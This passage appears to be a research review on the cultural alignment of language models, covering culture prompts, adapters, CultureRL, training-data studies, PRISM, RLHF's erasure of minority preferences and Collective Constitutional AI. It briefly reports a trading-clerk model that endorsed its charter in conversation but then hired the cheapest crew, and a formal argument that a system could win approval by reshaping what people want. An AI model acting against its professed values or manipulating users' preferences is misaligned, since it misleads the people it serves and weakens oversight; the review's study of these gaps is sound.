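Language models, like people, often fail to act on the values they profess. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they chose in situations where those values were relevant. The two matched poorly, and the size of the gap varied by culture and topic. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found the same problem in ten newer models. It also found that American and Chinese models expressed nearly identical values, while people's values varied a lot. This suggests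 that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whose values it expresses.

Even a test in which a model chooses an action from a list overstates what the model will do. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested models on customs from 75 countries and found that they picked the documented behaviour from a set of options far more often than they produced it in open-ended answers. A model might correctly answer in a quiz that guests in some country should take off their shoes, but leave this out when a traveller asks how to prepare for a dinner invitation there. Similarly, the trading clerk in Baines and colleagues' experiment endorsed its charter in conversation and then hired the cheapest crew. To learn whether a model will serve people in Bangladesh well, a researcher has to study the help it gives them, because neither a survey nor a quiz measures that.

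### Culture prompts

The easiest way to change a model's cultural alignment is to name a culture in the prompt. In *The Culture Within*, models given no cultural information fitted five English-speaking countries better than the others by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. When the prompt stated the relevant norm but not the country, answers were aligned 76% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Giving both raised this to between 93% and 96%. Models can therefore follow a custom described in the prompt much more reliably than they can supply it themselves. When the prompt described a false custom, models followed it somewhat less often for countries they already had good knowledge of.

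In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tried to align six models' survey answers with those of people in the United States and in China. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shifted towards either country when the researchers named it or changed the language of the prompt. GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stayed close to American answers even when prompted in Chinese or told to answer as Chinese people would. So a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to steer, and a model from a Chinese developer doesn't necessarily answer surveys as Chinese people do.

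Khan and colleagues found that when models were instructed to answer for a country, their answers were further from that country's than other countries' answers were. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries with a prompt from earlier research, and 1.94 times with an automatically optimized prompt. These ratios may exaggerate the failure. If a country's answer is a national average, it will usually lie between the available options, so a model that picks one option per question will be some distance from it, as would most of the country's citizens.

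*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also used software to search for better prompts. The gains depended strongly on the wording and the search setup, and some countries remained difficult for some models. The paper warns that its measure, which places countries on a two-dimensional map, may not predict appropriate conduct in conversation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) supports this warning. Asking commercial models to play a member of a culture improved their scores on Hofstede's questionnaire but didn't consistently improve their open-ended answers.

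The same study compared these role-played answers with those of subgroups within each culture. The answers were closer to those of some subgroups than others, and the closest subgroup differed between cultures and sometimes between models. Someone who writes the prompt "Answer as a Mexican" therefore gets answers that resemble those of some Mexicans more than others, without knowing which ones.

### Adapters trained on surveys and narratives

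Training an adapter can change a model more lastingly than a prompt can. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained one for each of ten cultures on World Values Survey data. They used 59 datasets to test whether each adapted model was better at recognizing offensive posts in its culture's language. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model catches most offensive posts and raises few false alarms.

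Training on the survey data raised the average score of an untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.8 to 27.2, but lowered the score of the version already trained to follow instructions from 30.0 to 28.0. Much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with culture, because practice at answering multiple-choice questions seems to have taught both models to give valid answers. About a fifth of each model's answers were unusable before the survey training, for instance because they ignored the question. Afterwards the share was 15% for the untuned model and 11% for the instruction-trained one.

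Adilazuarda and colleagues also checked whether each adapter had learned something specific to its culture. They tested every adapter on every culture's posts and calculated

distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / best score of any adapter)

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean posts and the Turkish adapter scores 40 on them, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average. The average would be 1 if every culture's own adapter scored best on it. The instruction-trained model averaged 0.76, and a chart of the scores showed little sign that adapters did best on their own cultures. The researchers interpret this as interference, meaning that survey training makes cultures more alike instead of preserving their differences. It could also mean that recognizing an insult in Korean depends much more on knowing the language than on knowing Koreans' attitudes toward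 their parents.

They then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of everyday scenarios that illustrate norms. These narratives consistently made the adapters more distinctive than survey data alone did, but their effect on how well the adapters recognized offensive posts varied. A community's stories seem to contain information about conduct that is missing from its members' ratings of abstract values.

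Training on values also changed the models' scores on a general test of subjects such as biology and mathematics. The untuned model scored 35, compared with 49 with the Bengali adapter and 20 with the Turkish one. Training on a values survey should not add or remove knowledge of these subjects, so the differences are a further sign that it changed how the models answered as well as what they valued.

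### CultureRL

Adapters trained on survey answers learn to reproduce those answers. Zhao and colleagues instead rewarded a model for open-ended answers that conformed to a country's norms. They selected 62 survey questions whose dominant answer differed between countries and grouped them into eight themes, such as religion, gender roles and work. They turned each country's dominant answers into statements, for example that Iraqis believe adult children have a duty to care for their parents.

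During training, a small model with 3 billion parameters answered 500 culturally relevant questions for each of nine countries. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against the country's statements on the same theme. An answer scored +1 if it supported at least one statement, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. In a check of 101 answers about Chinese norms, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the human labels 81% of the time.

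Zhao and colleagues trained one version of the model for each country and one for all nine together. On the World Values Survey, the joint version scored about 83% on the distribution measure, up from about 72% before training. A model they trained on example answers from all nine countries scored about 79%, so reinforcement learning itself added three or four points. The reward also conflicts with the measure, because it favours the dominant answer every time, while a perfect score requires reproducing the minority's answers as well.

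Reinforcement learning also carried a norm from the questionnaire into free conversation. When asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral, the Iraq version trained this way answered yes and cited the importance of family in Iraq. The model trained on example answers only listed considerations, although it had picked the dominant Iraqi answer to the related survey question. GPT-4o also rated the CultureRL answers better for most countries, but this is weak support because it judged them against the same survey statements that had guided the training.

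The answer would also probably not help the person who asked. The model would tell someone estranged from an abusive father in Baghdad that they must pay because most Iraqis think so. It would be treating a majority opinion as an obligation on everyone of the same nationality, which is the conformity that critics of learning values from a community worry about.

Zhao and colleagues describe the result as internalization. The trained model follows the norms without having them in its prompt, which is more than a culture prompt achieves. However, they didn't test whether the change would survive further training, including training that rewards different conduct.

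### CultureManager and interference between cultures

Training one model for several cultures can cause trouble because the right answer may depend on the culture. An "OK" hand sign means "fine" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes CultureManager, which stores what a model learns about each culture in a separate adapter. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, summarizes the web pages it finds and turns them into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture. When a text arrives, the model predicts which culture it belongs to, and the software switches on the matching adapter.

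The researchers tested the system on ten tasks, such as detecting hate speech, stereotypes and spam, in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. The table shows F1 scores averaged over all ten tasks.

| Method | One culture at a time | All five cultures together |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3 | – |
| Culture prompt | 48.7 | – |
| Training on survey answers | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| Training on survey answers with many added rewordings | 47.9 | 50.2 |
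| CultureManager (separate adapters) | – | 54.9 |

Interference depended on the data. Combining the cultures lowered the scores when the researchers used plain survey answers but raised them when they used the expanded data. Zhao and colleagues' joint model also had mixed results. It beat the single-country models on the survey for eight of the nine countries but did worse at recognizing harmful posts for seven. Combining countries may help a model learn to fill in a questionnaire but hinder it when it has to judge a particular remark.

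CultureManager's gains probably include much that isn't cultural. One of the largest was in detecting Chinese spam, where its score rose from 43 to 64. Zhang and colleagues note that spam is less related to culture than the other tasks, so the examples may mainly have taught the model what the task required. The router that picks the adapter is over 95% accurate on most tasks, but it can often succeed by recognizing the language. A router that relied on language would give the German adapter to a Turkish family in Berlin that writes in German.

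The adapters also helped a larger model less in one of the two languages tested. On the Arabic tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored 67.2 with a culture prompt and 67.6 with CultureManager. On the Bengali tasks, it scored 18.2 with the prompt and 50.7 with CultureManager. Separate adapters may therefore be most useful for cultures that a model learned little about in pretraining.

Not all tuning relies on surveys. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) presents a set of 1,500 questions and answers built from UNESCO's categories of cultural heritage and reports that culturally tuned models had 18% fewer cultural failures on it. The set measures respect for practices and traditions more than agreement with anyone's values.

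### Cultural content in training data

All these methods work on a finished model, and may be attempts to restore something that earlier training weakened. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, examined the training data that developers use. The researchers had a language model label 5.6 million samples by whether they contained cultural content, such as a festival, a custom or an opinion about national politics.

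About 65% of the pretraining documents contained some. The share was 12% in a collection of instructions for post-training, 18% in a collection of preference data and under 1% in data for training models to reason. One reason is that post-training concentrates on technical subjects. Mathematics alone made up 42% of the labelled instructions. But the share also fell within subjects. For the humanities and arts, it was 88% in pretraining, 49% in the instructions and 36% in the preference data.

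The remaining content was mostly facts, such as the names of foods and holidays, with less about preferences or how people behave towards one another. Sahu and colleagues suggest that this may be why models do better on cultural trivia than on unstated social expectations. Coverage was also uneven between regions. In Cohere Labs' own summary of *The Culture Funnel* (2026), India is the most common location in the cultural content, and only one African country appears among the top 50 in the pretraining data.

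The size of the fall is uncertain. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival than a short question is. They also took equal numbers of documents from most languages, which gave small languages a larger share of the pretraining sample than developers normally give them. People who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as cultural. These problems are unlikely to explain a drop from 65% to under 1%, but they could account for part of the smaller differences.

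The study counts opportunities to learn, so it doesn't prove that post-training makes models forget. In one experiment on how to use the remaining content better, the researchers labeled the cultural content of training samples without changing the samples themselves. According to Cohere Labs, this improved results by 8% on NormAd and 6% on a test of social bias. Training on a larger proportion of cultural data without labels helped less and weakened the model's general abilities.

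### A country label in place of a community

Most of this research treats a culture as a fixed label for a country or language. The survey respondents answered an interviewer's questions years before the model existed, and never responded to one another or to anything the model wrote. Like the players in the Overcooked study, they are therefore not a community in the sense used for the forum.

The model also differs from a newcomer to a forum because no member of the culture reacts to its mistakes. It receives the dominant answers from a survey that ended in 2021, and if opinion in the country changes, it will keep giving the old answers until a developer retrains it.

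Some methods come closer to an exchange. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes CLCA, which adapts models to a culture's values through simulated social interactions, and CARE, which learns from the preferences of native speakers. CLCA's simulated interactions can include responses to what a model has just said, as in the society that produced Alpaca's training data, but no member of the culture takes part in them. CARE does involve members of the culture, but they judge the model's answers rather than live alongside it.

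Cultural tuning also rarely involves a self-model. A prompt such as "You are a Turkish chatbot" assigns an identity for one conversation, and the tests check the chatbot's answers about families or insults. They don't check whether a model trained on Turkish norms would describe itself differently when nobody mentions Turkey, or whether that description would affect its choices.

A model might score perfectly on a values survey without having learned a country's norms. The World Values Survey mostly records what people value personally, while a norm depends on what they expect of one another. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found that people's judgements of what their community thinks differ from the sum of their personal values. In a country where most people privately see nothing wrong with divorce but expect their neighbours to disapprove, a model with the right survey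 answers could still break a norm by congratulating someone on a divorce in front of their family.

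## Whose norms are encoded: evidence from human feedback and public consultation

A developer who trains a model on human feedback, or on rules from a public consultation, builds particular people's judgements into it. Researchers can check who those people were and how far the model reflects their views.

Suppose the company behind the forum's assistant trains it on ratings from 100 members. Several things could go wrong. The 100 may not want what the other members want. Training may discard the preferences of a minority of the 100. The assistant may learn the members' contempt for beginners as well as their skill at finding bugs. It may stay curt after the forum has become friendlier. And the company may sell the same assistant to a school, whose pupils never shared the forum's norms.

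### A few people stand in for everyone

Some of the best-known feedback data came from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 Anthropic dataset of 169,352 comparisons between answers, all in English, from 115 people.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each conversation, participants wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked participants to discuss their values in some conversations and subjects that divide their communities in others.

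Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. The models' rankings also depended on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa.

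Kirk and colleagues then tested how well a few people can choose a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from their US sample and measured how well each group's highest-rated model suited the wider population. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. Groups of 100 men chose worse for everyone else than representative groups did. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

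No model could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular one in the US had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four they saw, compared with 25% for a random pick. The losses could be smaller in practice, because training a model, rather than choosing between finished ones, might produce one that suits several groups at once. But all the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so a broader sample might have disagreed more.

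Studies of particular cultures often rely on even fewer people. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, 2025) trained small models on feedback from annotators of different cultures and report that the share of harmful outputs from one model fell from 72% to 3%. They defined their 11 cultures by language, which would put Spain and Mexico in the same culture. For each culture, seven undergraduates decided by majority vote whether the test questions were harmful. Many of the questions were loaded, such as one asking how Arab xenophobia prevents people from embracing new ideas. A model could do well by refusing to answer all of them, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model learned what people in each culture find acceptable.

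### Answers that nobody offered

Even a representative group can choose only between the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. If the model that generates the candidate answers never writes a religious one, the group can't choose it.

To find out how often this happens, they worked with the survey company YouGov, which recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one took a balanced position between them, and one was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The analysis used two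 dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

The researchers scored each choice 1 for secular or self-expression, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional or survival, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages centred on the balanced position, but many people fell on either side of it on both dimensions. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, every model leaned almost exclusively towards secular and self-expression values. The models' scores matched only 41% of the human scores.

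Zhang and colleagues reached 41% by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting everyone at or above both. This method treats people who were more secular than any model as well served, which favors the models. Other choices exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer, although those people were evidently happy with what a model wrote. Each person also made only about seven choices per dimension, so someone who picked at random could easily have scored some distance from the middle. These problems make the exact percentage doubtful, but they don't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

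This lean affects what a developer can learn from feedback. When a model wrote four independent answers to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Asking for four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

They also tried to train Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions, using the requests from PRISM. Models fine-tuned on the original answers, which came from 21 models, expressed the intended value more strongly than models without this fine-tuning in only about half of comparisons, the rate expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers from a single model did so in roughly 70% to 90%. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the results, so the experiment tested whether the models could learn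 a preference from the data, not whether people would like the trained models better.

The same team used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators worked separately and explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request.

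### How a minority vanishes in training

A developer can recruit the right people, show them the right answers, and still lose a minority's view during training. Suppose 60% of the forum's members prefer answer X and 40% prefer answer Y. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores X higher by ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Standard training then adjusts the language model to maximize

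average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π stands for the trained model's probability of giving each answer, π₀ for its probabilities before this stage, and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which limits reward hacking. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has the odds

π(X)/π(Y) = π₀(X)/π₀(Y) × e^((r(X) − r(Y))/β)

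If the model starts out giving X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives X with odds of e^(4.05), or about 58 to 1, which is about 98% of the time. Dividing the reward gap by 0.1 is the same as raising the original odds of 1.5 to the tenth power. The same calculation turns a 51/49 split into 60/40, and with a 70/30 split, the model gives the minority's answer only about once in 5,000 responses.

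*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of distortion would occur even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. The starting model also matters, as these calculations for the 60/40 example show.

| Training objective | Starting share of X | Final share of X |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with no penalty | Any | 100% |
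| Standard, β = 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 90% | 93% |
| Standard, β = 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Preference matching | Any | 60% |

The standard method preserves the split if β is 1 and the model starts out giving every answer the same probability. A real language model never starts that way, since nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so the result reflects both its initial tendencies and the members' preferences. The formula also describes the model at the end of training. Developers may stop sooner, which leaves the model closer to where it started but not necessarily closer to 60/40.

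In the last row, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The model maximizes the average of

r − ln π

The bonus, −ln π, is larger for answers the model rarely gives. The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to e^r, which recovers the 60/40 split exactly. When the researchers first tried this on a small model, it produced text that hardly resembled language, because the reward model also gave meaningless strings some credit. They then applied the bonus only to natural-looking text. In tests on two models, this reduced the divergence between the language model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% compared with standard training, though a considerable gap remained.

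Actual models sometimes show this kind of imbalance. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. That study did not isolate the effect of the penalty, so other parts of training may have contributed.

Preserving the split isn't always better for users. As in Brennan and colleagues' model, matching the split lowers the average success rate, here to 52%, compared with almost 60% for an assistant that nearly always gives X. The minority benefits only if the assistant can tell who is asking, or gives both answers and says that people disagree. Matching matters more when someone wants to know what people think. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80.

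### Collective Constitutional AI

Written principles avoid this distortion at the stage of choosing rules, because organisers can count the votes for each rule directly. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, ran the first large trial, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe the trial produced the first language model trained on principles from the public.

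The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the recruiting company's tools didn't track. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in a pilot without this filter had given poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement.

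Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the training method could not give the model that ability. Before anyone counted votes, the organisers had therefore limited what the public could ask for.

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. To prevent the larger group from deciding everything, the researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus":

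GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.67. Another statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. About 86% of all participants support each statement, but only the second would have passed the trial's effective threshold of 0.723. The researchers arrived at that threshold only because they took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution.

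*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The paper is right that the formula doesn't remove this problem, because the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If 3% of participants have a disability and are spread across both groups, all of them could reject a statement and lower its score by only a few points. The public principles emphasized disability more than Anthropic's did, but the voting rule didn't guarantee that.

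The researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the result overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

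Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this by training two models that differed only in their constitution. Both did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a particularly large reduction for disability. It also declined to give political opinions more often, which made its answers two to three percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Its tendency to decline may also have improved its bias scores, because the bias test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, and a model readier to withhold judgement will rely less on stereotypes.

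The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether NASA had faked the moon landing, it explained why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. This answer and the reluctance about politics are both consistent with a constitution that values objectivity. But these are selected examples, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing and evaluating constitutions, also describes whether a model follows a specific principle as an open question.

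The trial resembles a community more than most feedback data does, because participants responded to one another's statements. But they voted only once and could not revise the principles after seeing how the model applied them. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, and acknowledge that such decisions need much more human input. If a constitution includes both honesty and kindness, much of the moral judgement lies in deciding what to do when they conflict.

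### Harmful, outdated and imported norms

Tay and Grok mostly repeated or followed what users had just written, but a model can also learn harmful patterns from years of ordinary conduct. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe language software that learned to link jobs with gender, and parole software that made racially biased recommendations because it had learned from biased records. They point out that such systems can prolong past disadvantage while making its origin harder to see.

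In PRISM, people gave lower ratings to replies that refused a request and to replies containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A reward model fitted to these ratings would discourage both, even when refusing was right or when a reminder that the chatbot is an AI would have helped someone who had begun to treat it as a friend. These effects were modest, however, since all the style and refusal features the researchers examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

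The public constitution didn't make its model more prejudiced, which is somewhat reassuring. But the moderators had removed hateful statements before most participants could vote on them, so the trial is better evidence about carefully moderated consultation than about what the public would have chosen without moderation.

Norms can also go out of date. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted in 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people. Many Americans have since used them for years and may now care more about dependence or privacy. A model trained on the 2023 principles would not reflect such a change. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that outdated preferences will become harder to correct as models grow more capable, because reversing a settled preference will take more retraining and do more damage to the model's other abilities. It proposes to test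 this by reversing a trained refusal at successive stages of a model's development and measuring the retraining required and the damage done.

In Baines and colleagues' experiment with trading clerks, replacing 2% of the training examples was enough to make a model mostly stop following its charter. This suggests that, at least for now, a norm is more likely to stay unchanged because nobody collects new feedback than because developers can't change the model.

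Companies then offer the same models to people around the world. Zhang and colleagues found that models also leaned towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less than in English. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. Language therefore affects a model's answers but doesn't reliably adapt them to its users. We can't tell from the study whether the lean came from English-speaking annotators, pretraining text or developers' choices, but users in Brazil, for example, have had little say in it.

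### When the agent changes the community

All these risks concern how well the agent represents preferences the community already has. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people also form preferences by interacting with technology, so an AI system partly creates the preferences it learns from. They distinguish four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone may want to keep scrolling, aim to finish an essay, think of herself as a serious student, and value learning. A system that learns only from her clicks learns mainly about her short-term wants.

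In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the world changes. Kanwal and Tran instead make people's preferences part of what changes:

(x, θ, b) at the next step ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is their beliefs. The system's action is a, and m is how its designers have arranged the interaction, for example which options appear first. Under the formula, the next values of x, θ and b depend on their current values and on a and m. A system that looks ahead could therefore earn more approval by changing what people want than by giving them what they want now.

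Kanwal and Tran would limit this with constraints. One restricts how much conflict the system may create between a person's layers of preference. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would still endorse how things went. This second test can fail, because someone whom a system has thoroughly manipulated may endorse the result. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation itself, but their proposal is a sketch, and nobody can directly measure most of its variables. A stricter rule, from Carroll and colleagues, would permit only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that under this rule the system would often have to do nothing.

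Good evidence shows that systems can change people. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people randomly assigned to leave Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. A third found that access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work more alike across people. None of these studies retrained a system on data from the people it had changed, so they don't test whether those people would change the system in turn.

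*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models the whole loop. People and AI systems share their estimates of some fact and update their beliefs according to how much they trust each other. The outcome depends on whether

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

is greater than 1, where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between humans and AI. In simulations with a value of 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.1, every one of 15 simulations settled on a false belief. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold, and with 10,001 agents, 0.01 is enough. The likely reason is that people hear their own opinions back from the AI and count them as new evidence.

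The model concerns beliefs about facts, and a norm has no true value that a group could get wrong. But the mechanism could apply to norms too, since people who repeatedly hear the same expectation from an AI may conclude that everyone shares it. The paper proposes to detect lock-in by measuring how much diversity a group's views lose. This measure is sensible, but people can also come to agree because they heard a good argument. To tell these causes apart, researchers could give some communities an assistant trained on their own recent posts and others an assistant trained only on posts from before it arrived. If opinion narrowed faster in the first set, the feedback loop between the assistant and the community would be the most likely cause.

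A feedback loop can also form without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of the forum's 100 members like blunt replies, the assistant is almost always blunt, and a quarter of the remaining members who dislike bluntness leave before each new round of training. The share of members who prefer bluntness rises from 60% to 67%, then 73%, then 78%. Approval climbs because the assistant is driving away people who disagree, but the developer concludes that it is learning the community's norms.

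### What the remedies cost

The main remedies reduce different risks, and each has a price.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Outsiders have a single set of norms to inspect and criticize | Many users get a model they wouldn't have chosen |
| A model for each community | Norms fit local expectations better | Every community needs enough feedback, and minorities inside it may still vanish |
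| Fixed limits around local norms | Communities can't teach the agent to cross certain lines | Someone has to choose the limits, and mistakes in them are hard to correct |
| Continued revision with a right to object | Norms can change, and people can challenge harmful ones | Repeated consultation, retraining and testing, with a risk that organised groups take over |

A single shared model is the cheapest to build and test, but the ratings in PRISM suggest that many users would prefer a different one, since no model was the favourite of most US participants. A shared model can serve some of these users better by adapting to the person asking or presenting several views. This is harder when it must make a single decision, such as whether to refuse.

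Small communities would struggle to train the separate models that Leibo and colleagues favour. Community Alignment needed 3,603 annotators for only five countries, and a forum with a few hundred members could not produce a similar dataset. Minority views within each community could also vanish, for the same mathematical reason. And a model trained only on data from its own users has a tighter feedback loop than one also trained on data from outsiders. Adapters are a partial solution, since communities can share the rest of the model.

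Group-aware consensus is a promising way to choose fixed limits, because it selects rules that different groups accept. But such rules tend to be general. If a rule required replies to be respectful, for example, the forum's regulars would probably call their blunt replies respectful.

Continued revision is the best way to deal with norms that go out of date, and consultation need not be expensive. Paying all 1,500 PRISM participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes each would have cost about £16,000. Retraining and retesting a model after each round costs far more. Frequent revision also makes a model easier to corrupt, as Brennan and colleagues' forgetful agent showed. A developer might therefore update rules about tone often but require several rounds of agreement before changing a safety rule.

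A right to object would let a single person force a review of a rule that most people like, which a vote doesn't allow. People would have to know what the rule is, which favours written principles. A pupil at the school that bought the forum's assistant could read "Choose the response that is most direct" and explain why it discourages beginners. She would also need someone at the company with a duty to answer her and the authority to change the model, which neither a dataset nor a vote provides.
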